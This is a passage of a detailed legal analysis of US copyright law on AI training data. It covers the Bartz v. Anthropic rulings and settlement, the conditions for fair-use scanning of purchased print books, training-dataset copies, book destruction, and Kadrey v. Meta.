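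Anthropic had pirated six of the plaintiffs' nine books before it bought all nine. Alsup held that the purchases did not excuse the earlier copies, because someone who copies a book from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop".

First sale covers only the copy the owner bought, so buying a paperback in 2024 does not license a file downloaded in 2021. Unlike a scan, the pirated file did not replace anything, and it stayed in the library alongside the scan.

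Anthropic also argued that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors, by borrowing them from a library as Google did or by buying them second-hand. Alsup answered that it had done neither. His answer defeats the argument as a defence to infringement, but the argument has some force as a measure of the authors' loss, because they would have earned nothing from a used copy either. Alsup allowed that Anthropic's later purchases might affect the amount of statutory damages.

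### From class action to settlement

When Alsup certified the class of LibGen and PiLiMi copyright owners in July 2025, he described Anthropic's conduct as "Napster-style downloading". According to the law firm Benesch, he left out Books3 because its files were less complete and had less catalogue information, which could have made it hard to identify the books and their owners.

The class covered only books with an ISBN or an Amazon identifier. The owner also had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These limits, along with the removal of duplicates, reduced about seven million files to a final list of 482,460 works, or roughly 7%. Many authors were left out because nobody had registered their books in time.

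Registration allows an owner to claim statutory damages, a set range of money per work, instead of proving actual losses. The normal range is $750 to $30,000. A court can award as little as $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the copying was lawful, and as much as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

The parties signed outline terms on 25 August 2025, and Alsup gave preliminary approval a month later. The $1.5 billion fund comes to $3,109 for each listed work:

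| | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used print book, assuming $10 | $10 | $4.8 million |
| Statutory minimum, innocent infringer | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary statutory maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum, wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The $10 price for a used copy is an assumption. Alsup's figure of "many millions of dollars" for millions of books suggests an average between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. At $10, the settlement cost about 300 times as much per book as buying a used copy, not counting the cost of scanning.

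Writers who objected to the $3,000 sum compared it with the $150,000 maximum, of which it is about 2%. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup pointed out that it was four times the ordinary minimum of $750, which is also the most common award. He thought the authors had a strong case on the downloads, but they still had to prove the facts to a jury and could have lost. Even if they had won, the award might not have stood. Judge Martínez-Olguín noted in her July 2026 approval order that an award of many billions can raise constitutional problems when a large class seeks statutory damages.

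By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the writer Courtney Milan's calculation that $3,127 remains for each claimed work after about $122 million is deducted for lawyers, administration and other costs. The net figure is slightly higher than the gross one because the unclaimed shares go to the owners who claimed.

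Authors often receive only half of that, because by default the money for most books is split equally with a publisher that still holds the rights. The publisher Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, so its share could be about $21 million. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

### What the settlement released and left open

Owners of the listed works gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with those books before 25 August 2025, including downloading them and training on them, but kept any claims about what the models produce. The wording of this release is broad enough to also cover past scanning of the same books, although the class action was about pirated files.

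Anthropic must destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files, except any it has a legal duty to preserve. According to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*, it does not have to destroy the scanned copies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also rejected an objector's request that Anthropic delete its models.

It is unclear how much the pirated books contributed to the models the public has used. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot. In the settlement, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained models on portions of both collections, so both can be true only if Anthropic never released those models commercially. Anthropic's statement does not mention Books3.

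There was no trial, so no jury decided whether Anthropic had infringed, wilfully or not. Alsup wrote in his preliminary approval opinion that the pirated library was not a fair use, "at least not on the summary judgment record".

Owners of books not on the settlement list kept all their claims, including owners whose books were only in Books3. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled those objections because these people had not given up any claims. But an author who did not register in time generally cannot claim statutory damages, and would have to prove what a single pirated copy cost them.

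Owners of another 1,802 works validly opted out by the deadline, and about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have since sued. Statutory damages for those 1,802 works would total about $1.4 million at the ordinary minimum and about $270 million at the maximum for wilful infringement.

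## What conditions must a scanned library meet?

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that, on the facts he described, it was fair use for Anthropic to replace its print books with scans. He did not write a test for scanned libraries, so anyone else relying on the Bartz order has to work out which facts mattered.

| Condition | Alsup's words | How much depends on it |
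| --- | --- | --- |
| A lawfully bought print copy | "purchased its print copies fair and square" | Essential |
| Destruction of the original | "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other." | Essential to his reasoning |
| No surplus copies | "There was no surplus copying" | Essential, but he did not say how strictly |
| No sharing or sale outside | "not for sharing nor sale outside the company" | Essential |
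| A purpose of storage and search | "to save space and enable searchability" | Essential, but easy to meet |
| No sign of insecure storage | no "inability to secure that valuable library against outside actors" | A fact that helped Anthropic |

Alsup's argument starts from the buyer's right to keep a book permanently, so he could not have reached the same result without a lawful purchase. The book's price and condition did not matter. A gift or a book that a library has sold should also qualify, because section 109 protects whoever owns a lawful copy.

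When the judge weighed the four factors at the end, he returned to two facts, the destruction of the print books and the ban on outside sharing. The limit on surplus copies follows from the same idea, that one file replaced one book.

Almost any scan would meet the storage and search condition, because a PDF with machine-readable text takes up less room than a paperback and is easier to search.

Alsup said the authors could sue separately over any leaked copies. This suggests that a leak would not make the original scanning unlawful, though it could still count against the company on the market factor.

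A company also has to be able to prove that it met the conditions, since Alsup held gaps in the record against Anthropic. A company that met them all but can't document it might still lose in court. Ropes & Gray advises developers to keep clear records of the purchase and destruction of each original.

If a scan fails to meet a condition, Alsup's reasoning doesn't cover it and the company needs another fair use argument, but the scan isn't automatically unlawful.

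### Five invented cases

If a company buys a novel, scans it, recycles the paper and stores the file with three backups, it has four files in place of one book. On a literal reading of Alsup's ruling, the backups are surplus copies. But he did not discuss backups and probably did not mean to forbid them. He accepted that the Ninth Circuit had been generous about the incidental copies engineers make while working. In *HathiTrust*, the Second Circuit also let the libraries keep their scans at four locations, because the service reasonably needed all four.

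The authors could reasonably reply that a company with backups doesn't have to buy another copy after a fire, while someone who loses a paperback does. But that advantage is small as long as the backups stay unused. If the company gave a working copy to each of three offices, its copying would look much more like Texaco's photocopying.

**A print original in a warehouse.** If the company scans the novel without cutting it and stores the paperback, Alsup's reasoning doesn't cover the scan, because the file hasn't replaced the paperback. The company has two copies and paid for one. Its argument that scanning saves space is also weak, since the paperback still takes up a shelf.

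The company could still argue that it scanned the book to search it, as Google and the HathiTrust libraries did, but Google's and HathiTrust's scans did not serve as general reading copies. Sealing the warehouse would probably be of limited help, since the Internet Archive lost its case even though it stored the paper copies out of reach.

Alsup did not say how soon after scanning the paper copy must be destroyed, and Anthropic's books briefly existed in both print and digital form. A company that keeps the loose pages for a month to check the scans for errors is probably safe, but one that keeps them indefinitely has the same problem as one that stores the print books in a warehouse.

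A parent company might buy one copy of a textbook, scan it, and let staff at two subsidiaries open the file. Judge Alsup wrote about sharing "outside the company" but did not have to decide whether a subsidiary counts as outside. If all the staff use one file on one server, the number of copies has not changed, and sharing with a sister company is hardly distribution to the public. If each subsidiary stores its own file, one purchase has produced two library copies, which is hard to reconcile with his reasoning.

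The parent company could have lent the paperback from one subsidiary to the other without permission, but the first-sale doctrine does not cover the scanned file. Each subsidiary could instead buy its own used copy for $10, which would cost far less than a legal dispute.

**Borrowed library books.** If a company borrows 1,000 books from a university, scans them and returns them, the scans add 1,000 copies. The company never owned the books, so it has no right to keep them in any form. Alsup wrote that a person who buys a textbook "owes no further accounting" for keeping it, but that reasoning doesn't cover a borrower.

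Alsup did not hold that scanning borrowed books is always unlawful. The Google project suggests that a borrower may scan a book for a specific new purpose, such as a search index. A borrower who keeps the scans as a general library lacks such a purpose and, unlike Anthropic, has not bought the books.

A company that buys, scans and destroys 50,000 books, then sells the files as a dataset, clearly fails the condition Judge Alsup mentioned most often, that the scans not be distributed. Giving the dataset away would be no better, since the Internet Archive lent its scans for free and still lost its case.

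It is less clear whether the sale would also undo the company's right to its own scans. Alsup's remark about leaks suggests treating the further copies separately. But a company that scanned the books in order to sell the scans was not just changing the format of its library, and a court would probably treat the whole operation as one infringing use.

### What the judge left open

Alsup did not rule on the contractors' own copies. These matter most if a contractor keeps the files after delivery, because it then has copies of books it never bought. The obvious precaution is a contract that requires the contractor to delete the files.

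A contractor hired to scan the same textbook for two clients might also save work by scanning one client's copy, pulping both, and giving each client a copy of the file. Each client has paid for one book and has one file, but the second client's file does not come from that client's book. Alsup's emphasis on replacement might support fair use here, but *MP3.com* weighs against it, because buying a CD did not entitle subscribers to the company's copy of it.

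Cloud storage raises a similar question because the file is stored on another company's computers. Alsup did not address it, so the most useful authority is Judge Leval's footnote in *ReDigi*.

### Why purchased e-books are different

It might seem simpler to buy e-books and skip the scanning. But Alsup considered only print, and his reasoning doesn't transfer well.

The first problem is that e-book sellers usually say in their terms that they are licensing the file, not selling it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a second-hand software case, the Ninth Circuit held that customers are licensees rather than owners if the copyright owner says they are, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use. A company with licensed e-books therefore lacks the ownership that Alsup's reasoning started from.

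The licence can also forbid copying or machine learning, and violating that term may be a breach of contract even if the copying is fair use. Publishers can print similar warnings in paper books, but these have much less force against someone who buys the book in a shop. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), an early first sale case, the Supreme Court held that a publisher could not use a notice inside a novel to control the price at which a store resold it.

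Many e-books are encrypted with digital locks so that they open only in approved software. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a person can violate this ban without infringing any copyright. The court did not decide whether fair use could be a defence, so a developer who broke a lock would be taking a considerable risk.

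The Act sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each book as one act, unlocking a million e-books would bring at least $200 million in damages. Buying a million used paperbacks at $10 each would cost $10 million.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from the ban on breaking digital locks. One exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities unlock e-books for text and data mining, subject to security requirements. Commercial developers do not qualify.

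An e-book without a digital lock avoids section 1201 but not the other difficulties. Because it is already digital, copying it into a library saves no shelf space and adds little searchability, so Alsup's justification for changing the format does not apply.

### Which other developers scan print books?

Anthropic's programme is the best documented because of the lawsuit. *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog SmarterArticles, cites the Washington Post's finding that contractors proposed scanning 500,000 to two million books in six months, or up to about 11,000 a day.

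Amazon does something similar. In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace that hides buyers' names. The seller agreed to put a tracking device from 404 Media, a technology news site, in one of them. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) reported that the book flew from California to Milwaukee, spent about two weeks in a distributor's warehouse and then went to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Employees there said they cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Amazon replied that it buys books "through commercial channels" to develop and improve its products and services.

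An anonymous employee gave more detail in Maiberg's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (2026). The stock included new books still in their wrapping, volumes that seemed to come from libraries, whole pallets of books in Japanese, and papers presented to the British Parliament. Workers scanned the barcodes to weed out duplicates. After scanning the books, they threw the loose pages into large boxes, mixed together.

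By this account, Amazon meets the first two conditions, and removing duplicates is consistent with keeping one file per title. After *Kirtsaeng*, buying books abroad should not matter. The reporting doesn't show who can open the files or whether Amazon shares them.

There is less evidence about other buyers. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) describes an email that 2077AI, which presents itself as a nonprofit that builds open datasets, sent to Dutch antiquarian dealers. The email listed 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, and asked for shipping costs to China. It did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions. If 2077AI did plan an open dataset of scans, Alsup's reasoning would not protect it.

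ISBNdb, a book data company, advertised bulk purchases of up to a million books for "LLM training needs", but told Fortune that it never launched the service. German and Swiss booksellers reported odd bulk orders, some linked to the Canadian company Zoom Books, which said the orders were part of its normal recycling and trading business.

Google already has many scans, but the current dispute over its models concerns files that publishers gave it. The plaintiffs include Hachette, Scott Turow, Elsevier and Cengage, according to *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI* (Katz, 2026). They allege that Google trained its Gemini models on works supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar, according to *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* (Southern, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims at that point.

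### Does the rule reward destroying books?

If destroying the print book helps make the scan lawful, a company that keeps the book takes a greater legal risk. SmarterArticles calls the destruction "load-bearing" for this reason. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction*, published in August 2026, blames the ruling for a wave of imitators and notes that some machines can scan a book without cutting it.

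Anthropic was cutting up books more than a year before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain why it did so. Cost is enough to explain it. In the price guides that SmarterArticles cites, destructive scanning costs about ten cents a page, and photographing a bound volume costs up to about £1.50 a page. At those prices, scanning two million books of 300 pages would cost about $60 million if they were cut up and up to £900 million if they were kept intact. The blog dismisses the difference as a rounding error, but it is too big for that, even though bulk customers surely pay much less for either method.

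The ruling may have encouraged later buyers. In July 2026, booksellers told Maiberg that their sales had jumped over the past year. The timing roughly matches the order, but the increase also fits a growing demand for text that AI did not write, which is easy to find in books printed before 2022. The objection is therefore strongest for a company that would otherwise pay for careful scanning and donate the books to a library, since Alsup's reasoning gives that company less protection than one that pulps them.

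SmarterArticles found almost no verifiable source for viral stories about the last copies of eighteenth-century texts being shredded. Copyright in books that old has expired, so anyone may scan them and keep the originals, and the ruling creates no reason to destroy them. In the United States, copyright has expired for everything published before 1931. The legal incentive to destroy originals applies to later books, and the ones at risk are obscure titles with small print runs.

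Anthropic told Fortune that none of its data programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. Dataconomy (2025) noted that the court documents don't show it destroyed any. But people would not normally call a local history from 1974 antiquarian, even if only a few dozen copies survive. 404 Media called the shipment that reached Amazon rare but didn't show that any title in it was close to disappearing.

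Critics also object to the secrecy. Goldin (2026), a librarian, argues in the essay *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* that there is no record of which titles are gone, so nobody can prove a loss. Anthropic did catalogue the books it scanned, so the claim is too strong in its case, but the public can't consult that catalogue. A company could meet all of Alsup's conditions without publishing a list. Some Anthropic employees were also uneasy about the project, according to Literary Hub's summary of the Post's reporting.

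Defenders can answer that the text survives in the scan, which is enough for a common thriller, apart from any ownership marks and notes in a particular copy. But if the scanned book was the last copy, the only surviving text would stay inside one company while the copyright lasts, because the conditions that protect authors bar the company from sharing the scan.

Copyright law does little to stop owners from destroying books. The Copyright Alliance concedes that the first sale doctrine allows it, but argues that courts should count the public interest in preserving surviving books against fair use. A court could do that because the four fair use factors are not exhaustive. Judge Alsup had no reason to consider that interest because the plaintiffs' books were easy to buy.

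According to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026), more than a dozen civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to decide whether "hoard-and-destroy" buying is an unfair method of competition that deprives rivals of source material. The claim is implausible for books with thousands of used copies in circulation. It is more serious for scarce books, especially because Alsup's reasoning requires each developer to buy and destroy its own copy. If 20 copies of a book remain and five developers want it, five of those copies would be destroyed.

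A court could remove the incentive to destroy print books by approving scans for search alone, whether or not the paper copies are kept, as the Second Circuit did for Google. But a court that dropped the destruction condition would probably want to limit how much of the scanned text a company's staff could read, as Google did by showing only short extracts.

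## Does the permission to scan extend to training datasets?

The permission to scan covers only one digital file for each purchased book, kept inside the company that bought it, so it does not extend to training datasets. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also approved the copies that Anthropic made from those files to train its models, but for a separate reason with its own conditions. A company that has scanned its books lawfully therefore still has to justify every dataset it makes from them.

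### From the shelf to the model

Andrea Bartz's novel *The Spare Room* makes a clean example, because Anthropic bought and scanned it but apparently never pirated it. Alsup did not say which books went into which model, only that at least one book by each of the three writers went through every stage. If Anthropic's engineers picked *The Spare Room*, this is what happened to it:

| Stage | What happened | Copies in existence | Alsup's justification |
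| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Print copy | Anthropic bought the book | 1 | The purchase, so no need for fair use |
| Library scan | Contractors scanned the pages and discarded the paper | 1 | The file replaced the book, saved space and allowed searching |
| Working copy | An engineer copied the file into a training set | 2 | Training |
| Cleaned copy | Software removed headers, footers and page numbers | 3 | Training |
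| Tokenised copy | Software turned the text into numbers | 4 | Training |
| Repeats | The training process copied the numbers over and over | Too many to estimate | Training |
| Trained model | The model kept a compressed version of the text, as Alsup assumed | At least one more per model | Training |

The count assumes that Anthropic deleted nothing along the way.

To tokenise a book, the software simplified some words (turning "studying" into "study", for instance), split the text into short strings of characters and replaced each string with a number from a dictionary Anthropic had made. Training then used trial and error to find the statistical relationships between these fragments, both within the book and across trillions of fragments from other books and websites.

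Alsup allowed the scan because it replaced the print book. That reason doesn't cover the working copies, which don't replace anything. The scan's lawful status still helps Anthropic at the later stages, because its engineers were copying from a file the company was entitled to have.

### Why the training copies were fair use

Alsup called the purpose of training transformative, "spectacularly so". Anthropic used Bartz's novels, which people read for the story, to build a system that responds to new text with new text. Alsup could hardly imagine a use further from ordinary reading.

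The authors argued that training a model is like teaching a person to read and write, and that they were entitled to stop Anthropic from doing it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay "for getting their hands on a text in the first instance", but that it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He gave a similar answer to the complaint that the models had memorised the creative parts of the books, reasoning that someone could memorise the modern classics and write in a blend of their styles without infringing, because copyright does not protect methods or ideas.

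Alsup's comparison of training to human reading explains less than he wanted it to. A person who reads a novel makes no copy of it, while Anthropic made so many copies that it could not estimate the number. Authors don't own what readers learn from their books, but it doesn't follow that a reader may photocopy a whole book to learn from it. The ruling rests on the transformative purpose of training, which Alsup extended to any copies that the training "reasonably required".

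The authors also argued that the law should not let computers do everything that people may do. They cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), in which a judge in Delaware ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool to compete with an existing one. Alsup distinguished the case because Ross's tool did the same job as its rival and wrote nothing new. He preferred *White v. West Publishing* (2014), where a New York judge found fair use, and said its facts were much like those of a model that drafts legal text. That comparison is generous, because *White* concerned a lawyer's briefs that legal publishers had put into searchable databases, so it supports copying for search better than copying for training.

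The nature of the books weighed against Anthropic, which wanted "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of".

Alsup accepted that Anthropic had copied whole books. But he followed Judge Leval's view in the Google Books case that how much a copier makes available to the public as a possible substitute matters more than how much it copies. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that any of their text reached Claude's users.

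Their stronger point was that Anthropic didn't need their books. It could have hired writers to produce good examples, paid engineers to improve bad ones, or spent more on electricity for extra rounds of training. Alsup took this as true but answered that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. A model trained only on books would need millions of them, and one trained on a mixture of texts would still need hundreds of thousands. Given those quantities, he thought using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other.

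This part of the reasoning helps the biggest copiers most. A company that trained a small model on 200 novels by one living writer couldn't argue that it needed an enormous volume of text. It would have to explain why it needed those particular novels and why it couldn't ask one person for permission.

The authors claimed two kinds of market harm. The first was that models would produce a flood of competing works, which Alsup compared to the result of teaching schoolchildren to write well. The second was lost fees for licensing books as training material. Anthropic answered that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the licences were worth. The evidence could support either side, so Alsup assumed that a licensing market could develop. He then held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to that market.

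The authors had cited *Texaco*, among other cases, where lost licence fees did count. Alsup replied that those cases involved uses that the law reserves to the copyright owner. On its own, that reply is circular, because a court can't tell whether a use is reserved to the owner until it has decided whether the use is fair. Alsup avoided the circularity by relying on the transformative purpose of training. A judge who found training less transformative would probably count the lost fees too, so the purpose and market-effect factors would both shift against fair use.

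Both positions are now before Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation. Sag argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that robust markets for training licences already exist.

Alsup's approval of training also depended on Claude's output, which Anthropic filtered with software to stop infringing text from reaching users. A company could therefore handle its books properly and still weaken its defence for the training copies if its product later reproduced their text. Scans that stay in the library don't carry this risk.

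### Would either justification survive without the other?

If an appeals court held that training was not fair use, a library like the one Alsup described should still be lawful, because his reasons for allowing the scans don't depend on training.

But that answer depends on the library having a purpose besides training, which Anthropic denied. In a motion filed three weeks after the ruling, Anthropic (2025) argued that the court had misread the evidence when it described a "general-purpose library". Tom Turvey, who ran the scanning, had testified that building a research library and training models were "one and the same". According to the company, the plan to "store everything forever" came straight after a remark that all its models would use the books' data, and "general purpose" in the same document described a model, not a library.

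Anthropic defended its pirated copies by arguing that storing a book is only the first step in training. If so, a ruling against training would probably make the scans unlawful too. The same goes for a company that scans a batch of books for a single training run and deletes the files a month later, since it could hardly claim that it scanned them to save shelf space.

The Second Circuit's reasoning in the Internet Archive case suggests that an appeals court might reject Alsup's view of format changes. If that happened but the training ruling stood, the training purpose could probably still justify scanning the books that a company actually trained on. Nobody can train a model on paper, so the scan is a necessary step. The company also bought the books before copying them, as Accolade did with Sega's games, so it avoids the main objection to the pirated files.

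That argument would probably fail for the other books. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), Alsup wrote that a company claiming fair use must show how much of the copied material it used, and for what purpose. He complained that Anthropic had still not said which pirated books it had used to train its models. He was writing about the downloads, but the burden of proof is the same for scans.

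If a company had scanned a million books and could show that it trained on 300,000 of them, the other 700,000 scans would have no justification. Statutory damages for those scans would total $525 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, assuming the owners had all registered their copyrights in time.

Anthropic defended keeping at least some of the unused books. It said that a developer needs time to gather and assess texts, and keeps the raw files to reprocess them as techniques improve or to compare old methods with new ones. It added that a developer who deleted training data at once might be accused of destroying evidence. These reasons do not apply to the books that engineers had already ruled out.

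Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* points out another problem, that a company could keep one model that trains on everything it owns, leaving none of the unused files on which Alsup relied. A rule that excuses only the books a developer has trained on gives it a reason to train on more. The group, which supports authors who want their work widely available, also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate library copies from training copies when only the developer knows which books it used.

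A court could avoid the difficulty by judging every copy by its ultimate purpose, as Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did with Meta's downloads in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). That approach would protect scans made for training even if the format change was not fair in itself. Stein may be the next judge to choose between the two approaches. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported in November that the written arguments on fair use in the Guild's case against OpenAI were complete and that the court would schedule a hearing.

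### Copies that the judge did not rule on

Alsup did not decide whether engineers could lawfully copy books from the library for purposes other than training, because he knew too little about those copies. When the authors asked Anthropic about its copying, it replied that questions about anything beyond training its commercially released models were too broad.

His later class certification order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggests some possible uses for the other copies. Anthropic checked its collections for duplicates and studied how different categories of book affected its models. Outsiders sometimes asked it to remove groups of books, which it then had to find. It also wanted to compare its models' output with known books and block any matches, and researchers sometimes wanted to look up a book.

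Courts would probably not treat all these uses the same way. A company can find duplicates by running each text through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash value, and comparing the codes. The Google Books decision supports this use because it yields information about the books without giving anyone the text to read. An engineer who copies a programming textbook to a laptop to study it is in much the same position as the Texaco scientist with his desk files, and would probably lose.

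In the Bartz order, Alsup relied on Anthropic's output filtering when he found the training fair, but he expressly set aside any copies of books that the filtering software might have used, because neither side had raised them. Such copies are probably lawful, since a filter needs copies of books to compare its output with, much as the plagiarism checker that the Fourth Circuit allowed needed papers to compare submissions with.

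Alsup also did not consider the steps that refine a model after its main training. Developers often adjust the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts and test it on others. Refining a model is still training, so Alsup's reasoning would probably extend to it, although his argument about volume gives less support for using a small set. His reasoning is harder to apply to testing, because a model does not learn from a book while being tested on it.

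The question no longer matters for many books, because the settlement released claims over past copying, and that release probably covers whatever the engineers did with them. But Anthropic also scanned books that it had never taken from the two pirate collections in the settlement, and the copyright owners of those books can still raise the question.

### Passing a dataset on

Suppose a company has scanned 50,000 books and sends the cleaned text to a contractor, which will format it and run the training on its own computers. The justification for scanning doesn't cover this transfer, because the text has left the company, but the justification for training may. Alsup said the training must reasonably require the copies, but he did not say the developer's own staff had to make them. Sending the text to a contractor doesn't release it to the public, and the authors lose no sales if the contractor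 deletes the files after the job.

The Google Books project shows that several organisations can hold copies of the same scans without losing fair use. Google let the libraries keep digital copies of the books they had lent it. Alsup contrasted Anthropic's pirated library with the care Google and the libraries took to prevent unauthorised uses, using technical measures and legal agreements. But a contractor that keeps the text and offers it to its next client is selling copies of books rather than helping one developer train a model.

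It's harder to defend a company that gives the 50,000 books to another laboratory. The second laboratory would use them for the same transformative purpose, but it never paid for them, and Alsup assumes that someone has paid for the text when he makes his comparison with human readers. The company also made this copy to give away, not to train its own model, so the copy may well be one of those whose status Alsup left undecided.

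If five laboratories shared the dataset in this way, one purchase of 50,000 books would supply 250,000 library files, and nobody would have paid for 200,000 of them. The laboratories could argue that they would otherwise have bought second-hand copies, which earn authors nothing, but Alsup rejected that argument for Anthropic's pirated books. Two laboratories training one model together have a better case, since they could present the shared copies as part of a single training process.

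The federal government's brief in the OpenAI litigation would only partly help the second laboratory. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government wants courts to judge each use separately and to distinguish internal training copies from public outputs. That supports the laboratory's training, but the government's argument does not address how a developer got the works, as Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* points out.

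**Publishing for research.** A public dataset of full texts has the weakest case for fair use. Books3, for example, paired the text of each book with a filename, so anyone who downloaded it could rebuild the books. A university that posted its own scans online would give the public the same thing, even if it had bought and destroyed a paperback for every file. Alsup found it reasonable to copy whole books for training because the public got none of the text, but a public dataset would provide all of it.

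Publishing the tokenised version would not solve the problem, because anyone with the dictionary could turn the numbers back into words, except those the software had simplified.

A research purpose helps with the first fair use factor. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, traces the practice of training on large and varied datasets to university researchers, who discovered that models improve as the data grows. It recommends that courts consider whether this university work had a fair use purpose. If it did, a researcher's own training copies should be safer than Anthropic's, since nobody is selling the result. Publishing the dataset is riskier, because a university can't ensure that only researchers download it.

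Authors Alliance thinks it unrealistic for small research teams to buy, cut up, scan and store books on the scale that Anthropic did. Buying 100,000 books of 300 pages at $10 each would cost $1 million, and scanning them at ten cents a page would cost another $3 million. Several universities could save money by sharing one set of scans, but Alsup's reasoning doesn't cover that.

A team could publish a list of the books it used, with the International Standard Book Number (ISBN) of each edition and a hash value for its text. Another team could then buy the same editions, scan them and check that its files match. Because a change in formatting changes the hash value, the two teams would have to standardise their text in the same way and allow for small differences between scans. The second team would still have to pay for the books and the scanning.

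A cheaper option is for one university to keep the scans on its own server and let outside researchers submit programs that return statistics but no text. This arrangement is much closer to Google's search tool than to Books3, and the Second Circuit has approved scanning whole books to provide information about them.

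## What have other courts said about training on copyrighted works?

Two other US rulings on AI training reached opposite results. In June 2025 a second judge in San Francisco held that Meta had made fair use of books in training its language models, but he warned that most companies doing the same would probably lose. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial notes. Neither company had bought and scanned print books, so the judges had no reason to consider Judge Alsup's ruling on that practice, but their views on training still matter to a company that did.

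### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. On 25 June 2025, two days after the Bartz order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim.

Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But most publishers could not license books for AI training because the individual authors held that right, and only one publisher quoted a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen, one of the pirate collections that Anthropic also used, to find out whether its books were worth training on. In spring 2023, after the question had reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the files. It stopped trying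 to license books once it had confirmed that LibGen already contained most of what certain publishers could have licensed to it. In early 2024 it downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several pirate libraries. Meta's downloads included at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

Chhabria had no serious doubt that the training was transformative. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, while Llama's users ask it to edit emails, translate passages or write code. Several of the authors had used language models themselves, for things like recipes and tax advice.

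Chhabria did not rely on Alsup's comparison with human readers. Law professors supporting the authors had used that comparison against Meta, arguing that if training resembles reading, it has the same purpose as the book. Chhabria answered that training is unlike human reading because a model predicts a word removed from a passage and adjusts itself according to the result, billions or trillions of times.

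Like Anthropic, Meta cited the decisions that allowed companies to copy console software to make compatible products. Chhabria found that they did not apply, because the copiers in those cases wanted only the functional parts of the code. A language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express themselves. He distinguished Google Books on similar grounds, since Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish. On this view, a company can't defend its training just by showing that the public never saw the copies.

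Chhabria counted Meta's commercial motive against it, but not heavily enough to change his finding on the first factor. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. He suggested that training for a nonprofit purpose, such as medical research, might be fair even if it somewhat harmed the market for the books.

### Market dilution

The authors argued mainly that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this for much the same reason as Alsup. Any copyright owner can say that the copier should have paid for the disputed use, so if courts counted that fee for a transformative use, the market factor would always favour the owner.

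Chhabria still expected AI companies to end up paying. This is consistent with his view that a lost training fee cannot prove a use is unfair, because a company whose use is unfair for some other reason will need a licence. He thought a licensing market would develop quickly if developers had to choose between paying for books and doing without them, and he dismissed Meta's suggestion that an adverse ruling would stop the technology from developing.

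The "other reason" he had in mind was market dilution, the loss an author may suffer when models flood the market with competing works that copy no particular book. A romance novel written by a model replaces one by a human author if a reader buys it instead, even though it contains none of the human author's sentences. Chhabria thought gardening books and lesser-known biographies were more vulnerable to this than the work of famous novelists. He wrote that machine-written books might not hurt Agatha Christie but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

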